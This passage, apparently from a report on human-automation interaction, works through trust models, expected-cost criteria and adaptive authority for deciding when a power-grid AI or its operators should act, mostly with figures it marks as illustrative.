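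The two models differ even more for experienced operators. After 100 successes, one failure lowers trust from 0.96 to 0.91 in the Beta model, because it is a small addition to a large store of evidence. Under the linear rule, the same failure lowers trust from almost 1 to 0.70. A simulator exercise with experienced operators could show which model is closer to the truth. (These figures are also illustrative.)

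Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested their model on existing data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. They identified three types of people: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed roughly as the model predicted; "oscillators", whose trust swung widely; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. These types do not match the clusters of Williams and colleagues, and neither study shows that a person would stay in the same group with another machine or in another year.

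Operators also hear about the AI from colleagues. Someone who starts a shift after the AI has made two bad proposals may distrust it without having seen either. *TIP* extends the Beta approach to teams by borrowing from reputation systems, which let a buyer judge a seller by other people's dealings with them. In a control room, the operators at one desk will rarely give independent evidence about the AI, because they discuss the same few incidents.

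In the other main Bayesian approach, the computer estimates a trust level that it cannot observe. The best-known example is OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015 for people supervising a robot. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, repeated for each moment in time. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists its four inputs:

- whether the robot succeeded or failed
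- whether the person intervened
- whether the person reported a rise, a fall or no change in trust
- an occasional rating of trust between 0 and 1

OPTIMo estimates trust by combining a prediction based on the robot's latest performance with what the person then did or reported. It can run for a while on performance and interventions alone, then correct its estimate when a rating arrives. For the line 12 AI, the inputs could be the graded remedy, the operator's override, a quick button press and the rating at the end of the shift.

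### Hidden-state models

Hidden-state models apply the same idea to a set of possible states. In the simplest models, the operator's trust is either high or low, and the computer keeps updating the probability of each.

Suppose the company puts the chance that an operator's trust is high at 0.70, and the AI then proposes a bad remedy. Earlier data suggest that high trust survives such a mistake 60 per cent of the time and that low trust becomes high 5 per cent of the time. The chance of high trust is now

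0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.435.

At the next overload, the operator accepts the AI's proposal. If operators accept 90 per cent of proposals when their trust is high and 50 per cent when it is low, Bayes' rule gives

(0.435 × 0.90) / (0.435 × 0.90 + 0.565 × 0.50) = 0.58.

A rejection would have lowered the figure to 0.13. (All these rates are illustrative.)

Trust can also be modelled with more than two levels. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) treats it as a hidden quantity in a linear equation with random noise, whose coefficients depend on what just happened. In the experiment, a robot cleared objects from a table while a person watched and could intervene. In the fitted model, trust rose gradually after successes and fell after failures. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a choice of action to such a model, so a controller can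 use the estimate of trust to decide what the AI should do next.

These calculations depend on how strongly behaviour is tied to trust, which changes with the situation. If five alarms lead even a distrustful operator to accept 90 per cent of proposals, an acceptance gives no information about trust, and the probability should stay at 0.435. If the computer still assumes the old rates, it will report 0.58.

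Jeevanandam and Jain's driving model has the same difficulty. It predicts that a driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above that driver's threshold for it, or if perceived risk is below the driver's threshold. A driver who is using the automation may therefore have any level of trust. Manual driving is more informative, because it implies that trust is not above its threshold. In a control room, even that inference would be uncertain, since an operator may take manual control because they know something about the grid that the AI does not.

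The results suggest that trust is often not the whole explanation. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people aged 19 to 31, who drove through a simulated town with construction zones. For nine of them, predicted trust crossed its threshold at least once. For three, only perceived risk crossed its threshold, and for the other four, none of the three quantities did.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether an operator's decisions reflect trust or something else, such as workload. A model that explains every override by a hidden variable called "trust" might fit just as well if the variable were called "workload". To distinguish trust from workload, researchers need a separate measure, such as a trust rating, or an experiment that changes one and holds the other steady. For example, the company could run the same sequence of good and bad proposals in the simulator with one alarm on the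 screen and then with five. If operators accept more proposals with five alarms but their trust ratings do not rise, the extra acceptances are unlikely to reflect trust.

Another option is to estimate trust as a range instead of a single figure. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, keep every combination of trust, risk and workload that fits a driver's reports and behaviour. If an operator reports 0.60 on a scale with steps of 0.05, and reports may be off by another 0.05, true trust could lie anywhere from 0.525 to 0.675. Observing whether the operator uses the automation can then rule out part of the range. In a study with 20 participants, this method predicted reliance better than a common probabilistic estimator, especially when predicting further into the future. In a control room, a range also shows the designer when an estimate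 is too uncertain to act on.

### From simulators to control rooms

Few researchers have connected an estimate of a person's trust to a running AI system and compared it with an estimate based on evidence about the system's performance. Ding and colleagues did so with CRiDiT, a chatbot testbed that flags over-trust or under-trust when the gap between the two estimates exceeds a threshold between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the task.

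The system's measure of the user's trust depends mostly on behaviour. Its designers initially weighted acceptance of the chatbot's answer at 0.7 and the user's ratings at 0.3, but the system squares and rescales these weights to 0.845 and 0.155. A user who accepts an answer with strong reservations will therefore receive a fairly high trust score.

The study covered 144 steps across 15 sessions. An observer secretly introduced flaws into some of the chatbot's answers and recorded how serious each one was. Ding and colleagues examined 25 events that lowered the chatbot's trustworthiness score. In 16 of them, the user's trust score did not change. The users may have missed the flaws, or they may have noticed them without the calculation reflecting it. These explanations call for different remedies, but there is no way to tell from the scores which one applies.

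The timing of CRiDiT's updates also created false alarms. CRiDiT lowered the chatbot's score before the user had seen the flawed answer and updated the user's trust only afterwards. In one session the gap between the two reached 0.384, which was classed as over-trust, but much of it disappeared one step later when the user reacted. A control room that compares the two figures should wait until the operator has had a chance to see the evidence.

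The testbed shows a static warning whenever it detects a mismatch. When the warning appeared without a prompt to the chatbot, the user's trust score stayed the same in 21 of 26 over-trust steps. Correcting flawed answers narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases of over-trust, but it did so by raising the chatbot's score, and in three cases the user's trust rose as well. The designers chose the scoring weights by judgement and did not test how much the results depended on them. CRiDiT therefore usefully demonstrates what can go wrong in such a system, but a grid company should not copy its thresholds.

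The wider literature has similar gaps. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023. Some of the models in these papers estimate a person's trust in a robot, and others calculate how far a robot should trust someone else. Fifty-four papers used deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, and 28 used probabilistic ones. Fifty-five tested their models only in computer simulations, and 30 used physical robots, mostly in laboratories. Vinanzi and colleagues call for more experiments with people and robots together, in less controlled settings.

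Participants in the experiments described here also differ from grid operators. Many were students or young adults who spent an hour or less with an unfamiliar system. An operator may work with the same AI for ten years, has a licence or a career to lose, and may see only one serious failure in that time. A model fitted to frequent small events in a simulator may poorly predict how trust changes after a single blackout.

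Individual differences make it harder still to carry a model over to new situations. When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted their driving model to a whole drive, it matched the reliance of 13 of 16 people more than 80 per cent of the time. For the seven people it described best, they then fitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time for four of the seven, but only 36 per cent of the time for one. The automation in that study never failed, so even the good predictions don't show how people react to a mistake.

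The grid company can run the same kind of test. It could fit a model to each operator's first 50 simulator cases, predict whether the operator will accept the AI's recommendation in each of the next 50, and compare the results with a simple guess that the operator will do the same as last time. If the model does no better than the guess, its trust estimate should not influence how much authority the AI receives. If it does better, the company still needs trust ratings from the operators to show that the model's hidden variable represents trust. It should also repeat the test after a software update or a serious error by the AI.

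## Choosing who acts by comparing expected costs

The grid company has error rates for its AI and its operators from the log and the parallel run. To decide who should act, it also has to put a cost on each kind of mistake, because people and machines tend to make different ones. An AI that flags every doubtful line misses few overloads but raises many false alarms, and an experienced operator may do the reverse.

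### The expected-value criterion

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It needs the probability of a failure, the rates at which each candidate misses failures and raises false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. The expected cost per case is

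p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F,

where p is the probability that a failure is present, m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. M is how much worse a miss is than a detection, and F is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing, so the benefits of right decisions are already included. The candidate with the lower figure gets the function.

Suppose that an overload is coming in one of every 100 checks and that missing it costs 1,000 units. The operator misses 10 per cent of overloads and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of safe cases. The AI misses 3 per cent of overloads and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases.

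| | Cost of misses | Total if a false alarm costs 5 | Total if a false alarm costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| AI | 0.01 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.28 |

*Illustrative figures.*

The AI lowers the expected cost of misses by 0.70 and adds 0.99 × 0.08 × F in false alarms. The two amounts are equal when F is about 8.8. If a false alarm only requires the operator to glance at the line readings, the AI should do the detecting. If every alarm sets off an expensive redispatch, the operator should do it, even though the AI is the same. A company can therefore reasonably let an AI issue warnings on evidence that would not justify letting it act.

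The break-even point also depends on how common overloads are. It rises to about 18 if there are two overloads in 100 checks, and falls below 1 if there is one in 1,000, because almost every check is then a chance for a false alarm. Storms make overloads more common, which strengthens the case for the AI as long as its error rates do not also rise. Costs can be ignored only when one candidate makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

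A designer can also use the formula to work out how precise an estimate must be. With false alarms at 5 units, the AI has the lower expected cost until its miss rate reaches 6 per cent, so the company only has to show that the rate is below 6 per cent. Three misses in 100 real overloads would not quite be enough evidence, because, starting from a uniform prior, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that the true rate was higher.

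The right balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with a system that pulls combat aircraft away from the ground. The aircraft system must raise very few false alarms, because each one interrupts a mission. Lift doors may reopen needlessly quite often, but they must hardly ever miss a person in the way.

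*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also calculates a break-even point from real decisions, comparing judges with an algorithm that scores the risk posed by people under arrest. When the outcome was failure to appear in court, the data supported preferring the judges if a false positive (a needless restriction on the arrested person) cost at least 1.63 times as much as a false negative (a missed court date). If a false positive is considered only slightly worse than a false negative, the data give no clear answer. The choice of costs is a value judgement, and a grid company should not leave it to the engineers who tune the alarm.

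### From averages to single cases

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, made a similar calculation for the control room of an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, a short circuit in one of the 30 tanks' sensors causes a false alert, so 99.975 per cent of alerts are true. Washing a full tank ruins the milk and costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can climb up and check the tank first, but if it is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

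Operators judged that they could tell whether a tank was empty about nine times in ten. Even when an operator thinks the tank is full, the chance that it is empty is still 99.8 per cent. The expected cost is then about 11 shekels for washing and about 748 for looking, so the operator should obey every alert. Looking would have the lower expected cost only if the chance of a false alert were above 13 per cent.

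But the nine-in-ten figure is an average. In one scenario the researchers showed staff, the shift manager had filled the tank half an hour before the alert. A full tank lasts about four hours, so anyone who knew this would probably have put the chance of a false alert far above 13 per cent. The average supports obeying by default, but operators still need a way to act on specific knowledge. In the line 12 control room, for example, an operator might know where a repair crew is working.

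An AI can apply the same arithmetic to each case, using its current estimate of the probability that a line will overload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes a system in which the automation either decides a case or refers it to a person, at a fixed cost per referral. The person's error rates depend on how many cases they already have.

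Suppose, with illustrative figures throughout, that the AI puts the chance of an overload at 2 per cent, a miss costs 1,000 and a needless remedy costs 20. If the AI decides alone, it should act, because acting has an expected cost of 19.6 and waiting has one of 20. An operator who is not busy, making errors at the rates in the table above, would bring the cost down to 2.4, plus perhaps 5 for the interruption, so the AI should refer the decision. With five alarms on the screen, the operator might miss 60 per cent of overloads and raise false alarms in 20 per cent of safe cases. Referral would then cost about 21, and the AI should decide. This result is uncomfortable because it gives the AI more authority when nobody has time to watch it.

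### Warning the operator or acting automatically

The criterion so far assumes that detection leads directly to the right response, but an AI that only warns still depends on the operator to act. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) models this step with a driving example. A car brakes hard, and the driver behind it does not react. A computer assesses whether the situation is unsafe and then whether the driver is already responding. If it detects danger and no response, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

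When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, automatic action prevents the accident with probability

P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised).

For a warning, there is a third factor:

P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(human responds to the warning).

Operator trust, workload and the time available all affect the third factor, the probability that the operator heeds a warning. Suppose the system recognises the danger with probability 0.95 and the operator's inaction with probability 0.99. Automatic action then succeeds with probability 0.94. A warning succeeds with probability 0.75 if operators heed it 80 per cent of the time, and 0.47 if they heed it half the time. In this model, a warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic action.

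Automatic action does more harm when the computer is wrong. In a safe situation with no human action, the computer intervenes with probability

P(danger reported in a safe situation) × P(inaction recognised),

and this probability is the same for both designs. A needless warning annoys the driver, while needless emergency braking may cause a collision from behind.

Inagaki and Sheridan do not assign costs to these outcomes, but expected costs can be calculated with the expected-value formula. Suppose again that one case in 100 is a real overload costing 1,000, and that the AI reports danger in 5 per cent of safe cases. Suppose also that a needless switching action costs 50 and a needless warning costs 2.

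| Design | Overloads prevented | Cost of overloads not prevented | Cost of needless interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | 94% | 0.60 | 2.45 | 3.05 |
| Warning, heeded 80% of the time | 75% | 2.48 | 0.10 | 2.57 |
| Warning, heeded 50% of the time | 47% | 5.30 | 0.10 | 5.40 |

*Illustrative figures. Some totals differ slightly from the sum because of rounding.*

The warning has the lower expected cost as long as operators heed it more than about 75 per cent of the time. A change in operators' trust can therefore change how much authority the AI should have, even if the AI stays the same. When operators ignore warnings, a company can let the AI act or find out why they ignore them. If there is one overload in every 100 checks and the AI gives false alarms in 5 per cent of safe cases, roughly five warnings in six are false, and operators who discount them are behaving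 sensibly.

The figures in the table also depend on operators recognising a false warning and leaving the switches alone. A high response rate is worth little if operators can't tell true warnings from false ones. If they acted on 80 per cent of false warnings as well as 80 per cent of true ones, the expected cost of the warning design would rise to about 4.5, which is higher than that of automatic action.

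Several things change between a car and a control room:

- **Time.** A driver has a second or two. The operator of line 12 may have a quarter of an hour, which should raise the chance of a response and leaves room for a check.
- **Detecting the human's action.** A car can easily sense whether its driver is braking. An operator who is arranging redispatch by telephone leaves no trace in the switching software, so the AI may conclude that nobody is acting.
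- **Duplicate action.** If driver and computer both brake, the car stops a little harder. Redispatch and switching together can overload another line.
- **Independent errors.** The model multiplies probabilities on the assumption that the computer's two judgements fail independently. One frozen data feed could corrupt both.

In both settings, a computer that delays its judgement collects more data and raises fewer false alarms, but it leaves a warned person less time to respond.

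Inagaki and Sheridan's other example is a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder, or ignore the driver's steering. Ignoring the driver's steering prevents the most accidents. But in simulator experiments where the computer made no errors, drivers accepted automatic braking well and did not fully accept having their steering blocked. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. If an AI objects to an operator's switching command, the equivalent of stiffening the wheel would be to require a second confirmation and show the reason on the screen, which seems a better starting point than refusing the command.

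### The dispute over final authority

Many designers would reject automatic action even if the table favoured it. *Ch3 Automation*, a chapter of design standards from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires the user to be in control of the system and the automation to be subservient. The chapter takes this from the aviation researcher Charles Billings, who, with David Woods and others, argued for "human-centred automation". Machines fail, often in ways their designers did not foresee, and the person responsible for the outcome should be able to prevent it.

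In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought five was too few for a real attack and had no confirmation from radar. He broke procedure and classed the alert as false. Sunlight on high clouds had caused it. Petrov could improve on the system's assessment because he had information it did not use and enough time to weigh it.

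A fixed rule about who decides can fail because people sometimes lack the time or capacity to decide. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse, who observed that people most need an aid when they are least able to instruct it. Inagaki gives the example of an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed and continue if it is above it. Close to that speed, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to act. Inagaki compared expected losses, allowing for false alerts and for a pilot who hesitates, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority well below the critical speed, and the computer should have authority very close to it if the pilot might hesitate. Between those two ranges, who should have authority depends on the situation.

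Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested whether a better display would solve the problem, as defenders of human authority could argue, and found that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between pilot and computer did. The display read "Go" or "Abort", so the pilot did not have to work out what "Engine failure" meant at the current speed.

Results were more mixed when Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant at three levels of automation. Letting the automation act unless the operator vetoed it (level 6) gave the shortest expected completion time. Letting it act and then report (level 7) put the least load on the operator. Waiting for the operator's approval (level 5) was best on neither measure, but because the operator was simulated, the study could not test whether a real one would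 have caught a wrong step.

Responsibility further complicates the choice of who acts. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control at all times, which on a strict reading would rule out automatic intervention. If the machine may overrule the driver, it is hard to see why the driver should be held responsible for the result. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that it may also be unwise to blame people merely because they had formal authority, when there was too little time for anyone to respond.

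The dairy study shows how easily that happens. Douer and colleagues measure an operator's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the alert is known. This share is zero for an operator who rightly obeys every alert. They then described an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk, and asked five employees how responsible the operator was. The control room operator assigned little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held the operator fully responsible, partly for not consulting the shift manager. Five people in one factory are weak evidence about managers in general. The supervisor also had a point, since a call to the manager who had just filled the tank might have saved the milk. Still, the case gives a grid company reason to write its rule on blame before the first accident.

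Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes assigning final authority according to which error would do more harm. Where a false alarm could be catastrophic, as in nuclear warning, humans should hold a veto and have a minimum time to think that nobody can shorten on the spot. Where a missed danger could be catastrophic, as in a reactor, the machine should be able to shut the plant down, and disabling it should require two independent officers and a notice to the regulator. Maggetti supports the reactor rule with a thought experiment about Chernobyl, where operators had switched off automatic shutdown circuits before the 1986 test. In the thought experiment, the crew ignores warnings from an AI that can only advise.

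This is a useful first question, but it leaves out how often each error occurs, which can reverse the answer under the expected-value criterion. Chernobyl is also a better argument for protecting shutdown circuits from tampering than for giving AI authority, because the plant already had conventional shutdown circuits. A grid fits neither half of the scheme. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that an overloaded line can trigger a cascade that ends in a large blackout, but a wrong switching action can do the same, because opening a switch does not put the whole grid in a safe state.

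Operators need to know in advance which instruction prevails when two conflict, regardless of who holds final authority. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) includes the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, where a pilot followed the air traffic controller instead of the automatic collision advisory. The pilot had the final say but only seconds to choose between them.

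For line 12, lack of time is rarely a reason to take the decision away from people. A forecast at 17:00 leaves the operator time to review the remedy, so the operator should keep the final decision. If the forecast arrives at 17:16, requiring full approval amounts to deciding to let the line overload. If the AI can instead carry out a pre-approved remedy, subject to a veto, people still make the decision, but in a meeting months earlier, when they have time to examine it.

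### Whether an operator and an AI together beat either alone

Human authority appeals to people in large part because they believe a person supervising an AI will do better than either working alone. The arithmetic looks promising with the error rates from the first table. The company could respond when either the operator or the AI raises an alarm, or only when both do.

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a false alarm costs 5 | Cost if a false alarm costs 20 |
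|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10% | 2% | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| AI alone | 3% | 10% | 0.80 | 2.28 |
| Either may raise the alarm | 0.3% | 11.8% | 0.61 | 2.37 |
| Both must agree | 12.7% | 0.2% | 1.28 | 1.31 |

*Illustrative figures, assuming independent errors.*

A combination has the lowest expected cost in both cost columns, though a different combination in each. The advantage comes from the operator and the AI making independent errors. If the operator misses every overload that the AI misses, and the AI repeats every false alarm the operator raises, then "either" performs the same as the AI alone and "both" the same as the operator alone. An operator who looks at a line only after the AI has flagged it comes close to this result.

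Experiments have mostly contradicted the hope that people and AI together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

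Combinations gained 0.46 over the better performer when that was the human and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. One set of experiments found both patterns with the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, as in a control room approval step.

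Those experiments mostly predate today's models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. Among the 171 effect sizes that allowed a comparison with AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. Better AI has not eliminated this shortfall and may increase it, because the AI is now more often the stronger partner.

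Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task had better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two performed better alone. Division of labour was not assigned at random across these studies, so it may not have caused the better results. The finding is consistent with setting authority function by function, but as of 2024 only three of the 106 experiments had fixed such a division in advance.

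According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone in an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Doctors and AI systems made systematically different errors, which cancelled out. A control room could copy this by having the operator note a preferred remedy before seeing the AI's, at least when there is time.

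*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how the errors of people and models must be correlated for combining the two to help. On a range of forecasting tasks, current models did not naturally meet these conditions, and prompting the models to err differently from people had little effect.

*Systems with Human Monitors* analyses an automated monitor backed by a person and finds that the alarm threshold that works best for the machine alone is not the best one for the pair. A supplier who tunes the line 12 AI in isolation will therefore probably deliver the wrong setting.

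Few process-control studies compare an operator alone, an AI alone, and an operator with AI, which is the comparison needed to decide who should act. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant with four groups of 23 people, ranging from a baseline group to one with AI advice. Every group included a human operator, so the experiment can test whether AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. The grid company should grade all three arrangements on the same cases. If the AI alone does best, the approval step needs another justification, such as a legal requirement or protection against rare failures.

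### Rare and very costly outcomes

Expected value works well for mistakes that happen often enough to average out, but regional blackouts are too rare for that. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a function to operators costs 10 units per case. Giving it to the AI costs 4 in ordinary mistakes, plus a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout costing 5 million, which adds 5. The AI's total is 9, so it is the better choice. If the true chance of a blackout is three in a million, the AI's total is 19, almost twice that of the operators. The comparison therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Ruling out a chance as high as three in a million would take about a million cases without a blackout.

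Even with a reliable estimate, expected value treats a certain loss of 5 as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing 5 million, but a company can budget for the first and might not survive the second. Deaths are even harder to express in the same units as redispatch costs. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria. One common alternative is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. On its own, that rule is too cautious for a control room, because almost every option, including doing nothing, could conceivably lead to a blackout.

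More data is only a partial answer. According to *Removable Defects* (2026), a system that must survive fatal events has to lower its miss rate in proportion to their severity. If a blackout would be ten times as severe, the tolerable miss rate is a tenth as high. The number of labelled fatal examples needed to prove that rate from data also grows in proportion to severity. The paper treats collecting them as a one-time effort that a long deployment can justify. For a grid, the obstacle is that there are very few real blackouts to learn from.

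It is more practical to limit the possible damage first and then compare expected costs. The company could allow the AI to switch only where a separate power-flow calculation shows that the grid would survive even if the AI chose the wrong permitted remedy. This limit depends on the accuracy of the grid model, but not on how often the AI errs. Because the grid would survive a mistake in the remaining actions, average costs are a fair guide to who should take them.

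Averages also undervalue the operator's own skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models checking as a test with a fixed false-alarm rate, in which evidence comes from a baseline, from human skill and from an automated checker. The chance of missing an error is

Φ(a − b × √(baseline + human skill + automated checker)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is set by the false-alarm rate and b is the size of the error. Take a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so that a is 1.645, and let b be 1, the baseline 1, human skill 4 and the automated checker 16.

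| | Checker working | Checker disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operator | 0.2% missed | 28% missed |
| Operator without checking skill | 0.7% missed | 74% missed |

*Illustrative figures.*

The operator's skill prevents one miss in 200 on an ordinary day, but nearly half of them on a day when the checker fails. Because a cost comparison based on ordinary days might find the training too expensive, the paper derives a reserve requirement for human capability. Under this requirement, the grid company would set a maximum miss rate for operators working without the AI, test them against it in the simulator, and pay for the practice even in years when the AI never fails.

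## Changing the AI's authority during operation

A comparison of expected costs may favour the AI in the morning and the operator in the evening, after a storm has arrived. In adaptive automation, the system's share of the work changes during operation according to set criteria. Inagaki gives an example of a change that does not qualify. Pilots have prepared an automatic landing, but a strong south wind forces them to use a runway without the necessary equipment. They must fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure. Control passes to them only because the equipment is missing, at a time when they need more help.

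### What can trigger a change

Inagaki groups the triggers into three classes.

| Trigger | Line 12 example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A second line disconnects, so the AI starts preparing switching sequences | The same event may overload one operator and not another |
| Measured state of the operator | The operator takes more than a minute to acknowledge an alarm | By then the operator may already have fallen behind |
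| Prediction from a model | Three phone calls and an overload will probably coincide at 17:15 | The model may not fit this operator |

*Illustrative examples.*

Critical events are the easiest trigger to build because the software only has to detect the event. Under "emergency logic" the machine then acts without approval, while under "executive logic" it prepares the action and waits for approval. The Aegis naval combat system offers both, along with a manual mode. In one mode the operator only presses the fire button, and in another the ship defends itself because no operator could react in time.

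Authority can also depend on how the human responds to an event. *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation* (Inagaki, 2006) describes a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot of a coming collision with the ground. The system does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but if the pilot does not respond, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control.

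Measured triggers change the AI's authority in response to signs of the operator's workload, such as task performance, heart rate or pupil size. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* notes that workload depends on a person's capacity as well as on the task, and that fatigue lowers capacity while training raises it. Measurements can track these differences between people, but operators may dislike constant monitoring, and sensors may react to brief fluctuations.

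Designers use models to try to adjust the AI's authority before the operator's performance drops. Some models compare an operator's actions with known plans to infer what the operator intends. Others treat tasks as customers queuing for one server, or predict which tasks will interfere with each other because they need the same mental resources. Kaber and Riley used a decline in performance on a secondary task as an early sign that people needed help with the main one. In a control room, slow responses to minor alarms might precede a missed overload.

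Experiments have given mixed results on whether the person or the computer should start a change in control. Inagaki cites one that found a slight disadvantage when the computer did so. In others, it was better for the computer to start the change when workload jumped unexpectedly, and tired people were less likely to switch automation on even when they were supposed to. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

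Adaptive automation is meant to regulate workload, so it tends to give the machine more to do when people are busiest. Storms make the line 12 operators busy, but they also cut the AI's estimated success rate from 0.989 to 0.818. A trigger based on workload alone would therefore raise the AI's authority just when its estimated success rate falls. The grid company should let workload raise the AI's authority only up to a limit that depends on the trustworthiness estimate, and bring in a second operator before a storm.

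### Trust in automation that changes its own role

In an experiment on fault management under time pressure, published in 2000, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh varied the reliability of an automatic fault diagnosis and the speed at which faults developed, and compared manual with adaptive fault management. These factors affected how well people controlled the process, whether they avoided accidents and needless shutdowns, and how much they trusted the system and themselves. *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, by Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in a warning system and made them slower to brake.

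*Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) studied systems that can change their own level of automation and act when time is short. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when people disagreed with it and it was right. When people could not stop its safety actions, trust held steady if the automation was completely reliable but tended to fall if it was highly reliable yet imperfect. No grid AI will be completely reliable, so a company that removes the operators' veto should expect to lose some of their trust even if the AI performs well.

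After a failure, operators' trust can also return too quickly for their wariness to serve as a safeguard. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, put 20 students in a driving simulator with a cruise control that could not brake hard enough for emergencies. An alert told them when to brake themselves. On average, they took 1.62 seconds to brake before they had the alert, 1.29 seconds after a run of correct alerts, and 2.63 seconds when the alert then failed to sound. Ten of the students had a second missed alert immediately afterwards and responded in 1.73 seconds, so the first miss had made them watchful. But ratings of the alert soon recovered. A grid company therefore cannot assume that one bad remedy will keep its operators alert for months.

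### How a trust-aware controller works

Some researchers use software that estimates the operator's trust and adjusts the machine's behaviour to suit it. The usual tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a hidden-state model that is also used to choose actions. Suppose the line 12 software can show either a plain proposal, with an "accept" button, or a guided one, which makes the operator step through the predicted power flows before accepting.

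1. The hidden state is the operator's trust, which is either high or low. The model also includes things the software can observe, such as the load on line 12.
2. The observations are what the operator does, for example accepting a proposal or rejecting it.
3. The belief is the probability that trust is high, which the software updates after every case. In the earlier calculation, it was 0.58 after the operator accepted a proposal and 0.13 after a rejection.
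4. The reward, here written as a cost, measures how well the case turns out. Suppose a plain proposal costs 15 units on average when trust is high, because the operator misses many wrong remedies, and 6 when trust is low. A guided proposal costs 9 in both cases, mostly in time.
5. The policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. At 0.58, a plain proposal has an expected cost of 0.58 × 15 + 0.42 × 6 = 11.2, so the software should choose the guided one. At 0.13, the plain proposal costs only 7.2 and is the better choice.

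(All these figures are illustrative.)

That policy looks at one case only. A full POMDP also counts the effect on later cases. If b is the belief and a an action, the lowest expected cost is

V(b) = the minimum over a of [cost(b, a) + γ × expected V(next belief)],

where γ, a number just below 1, gives later costs slightly less weight. The software may therefore choose a plain proposal that costs a little more today, because it can then see whether the operator checks the power flows unprompted.

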